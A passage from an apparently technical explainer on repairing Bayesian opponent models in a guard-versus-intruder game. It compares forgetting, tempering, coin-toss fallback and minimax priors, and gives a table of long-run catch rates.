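Forgetting is most useful if the opponent changes. If the intruder behaves like A for 100 nights and then like B, an ordinary posterior takes about another 100 nights to return to even odds, compared with about 14 when λ = 0.95. Forgetting also prevents the agent from getting stuck because of a long run of old evidence. Against the self-confirming intruder from earlier, posterior-mode play had a 24% chance of staying at the worse gate forever, for an expected loss of 0.024 a night. With λ = 0.95, the agent keeps switching and spends roughly a tenth of its nights there, which reduces the loss to about 0.01.

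Against the alternating intruder, forgetting is harmful. The odds no longer return to even after every second night, because the latest move outweighs the one before. The agent therefore always guards the gate the intruder used the night before, so it never catches the intruder after the first night.

### Falling back on a guaranteed strategy

If the test keeps rejecting the list, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest the agent could switch to a maximin strategy, which is equilibrium play in a zero-sum game. The table compares long-run catch rates for posterior-mode play with each repair.

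| Repair | Truth 0.6, candidates 0.9 and 0.4 | Alternating intruder, candidates 0.7 and 0.3 | Truth 0.6, candidates 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Learner that tracks the last move | 0.60 | Nearly 1 | 0.60 |
| Tempering | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Sum posterior | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Forgetting, λ = 0.95 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Coin toss after the test rejects the list | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

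The coin toss improves the first two cases but lowers the payoff in the third, where the wrong candidate was leading the agent to the right gate. The agent could avoid this loss by switching only when its payoff was below what equilibrium play guarantees, much as Bayes-ToMoP monitors its win rate. This is slower in the first case, where the agent's catch rate is only 0.1 below the guarantee and the shortfall would take about 220 nights to reach three standard deviations. Of the repairs in the table, only the coin toss guarantees 0.5 a night against the exploiting intruder.

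In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) optimise the agent's policy against the worst-case prior over partners, so it is cautious from the start rather than only after a test fails. In experiments that included cooperative cooking tasks, this approach was more robust than self-play, fictitious play and best-response learning.

With the candidates 0.9 and 0.4, the worst prior gives the 0.9 candidate a weight of 0.2, which makes both gates equally good. The policy with the best worst case is then to toss a coin, which is safe against any intruder. But if the candidates are 0.7 and 0.6, the same method always guards Left. The guard would expect to catch the intruder on at least 60% of nights, but would never catch one who always came Right, because the worst case covers only the candidates on the list and mixtures of them.
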